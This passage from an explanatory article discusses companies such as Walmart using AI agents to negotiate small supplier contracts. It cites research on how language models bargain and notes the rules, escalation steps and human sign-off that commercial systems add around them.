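Companies have already begun to let agents negotiate with suppliers. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at a scale that no human team could manage, and that the resulting contracts are binding. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart's agents handle small purchases from thousands of suppliers. Purchasing managers would not have time to negotiate each of these contracts, so the alternative to an agent is often a standard offer without negotiation.

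That makes the business case for an agent easier to make than it would be in negotiations over a person's flat or salary. An agent that gets a slightly better payment date on thousands of small contracts can be worth using even if a skilled negotiator would have done better on each one. Its use is not evidence that the suppliers got good terms or had capable agents of their own.

Commercial systems also leave less to the language model than the experiments do. According to Liang and Xu, they usually add rules for approving a contract, databases for checking costs, procedures for passing difficult cases to a person, and human sign-off. Liang and Xu left these out to see how the models bargain without help. For a narrow task such as agreeing a freight rate, a company may not need a language model to choose the offers, since small language models mostly lost to purpose-built software in de Avila-Armenta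 and colleagues' tournament. The company could use a formula to set the price and have the language model explain the offer to the supplier.
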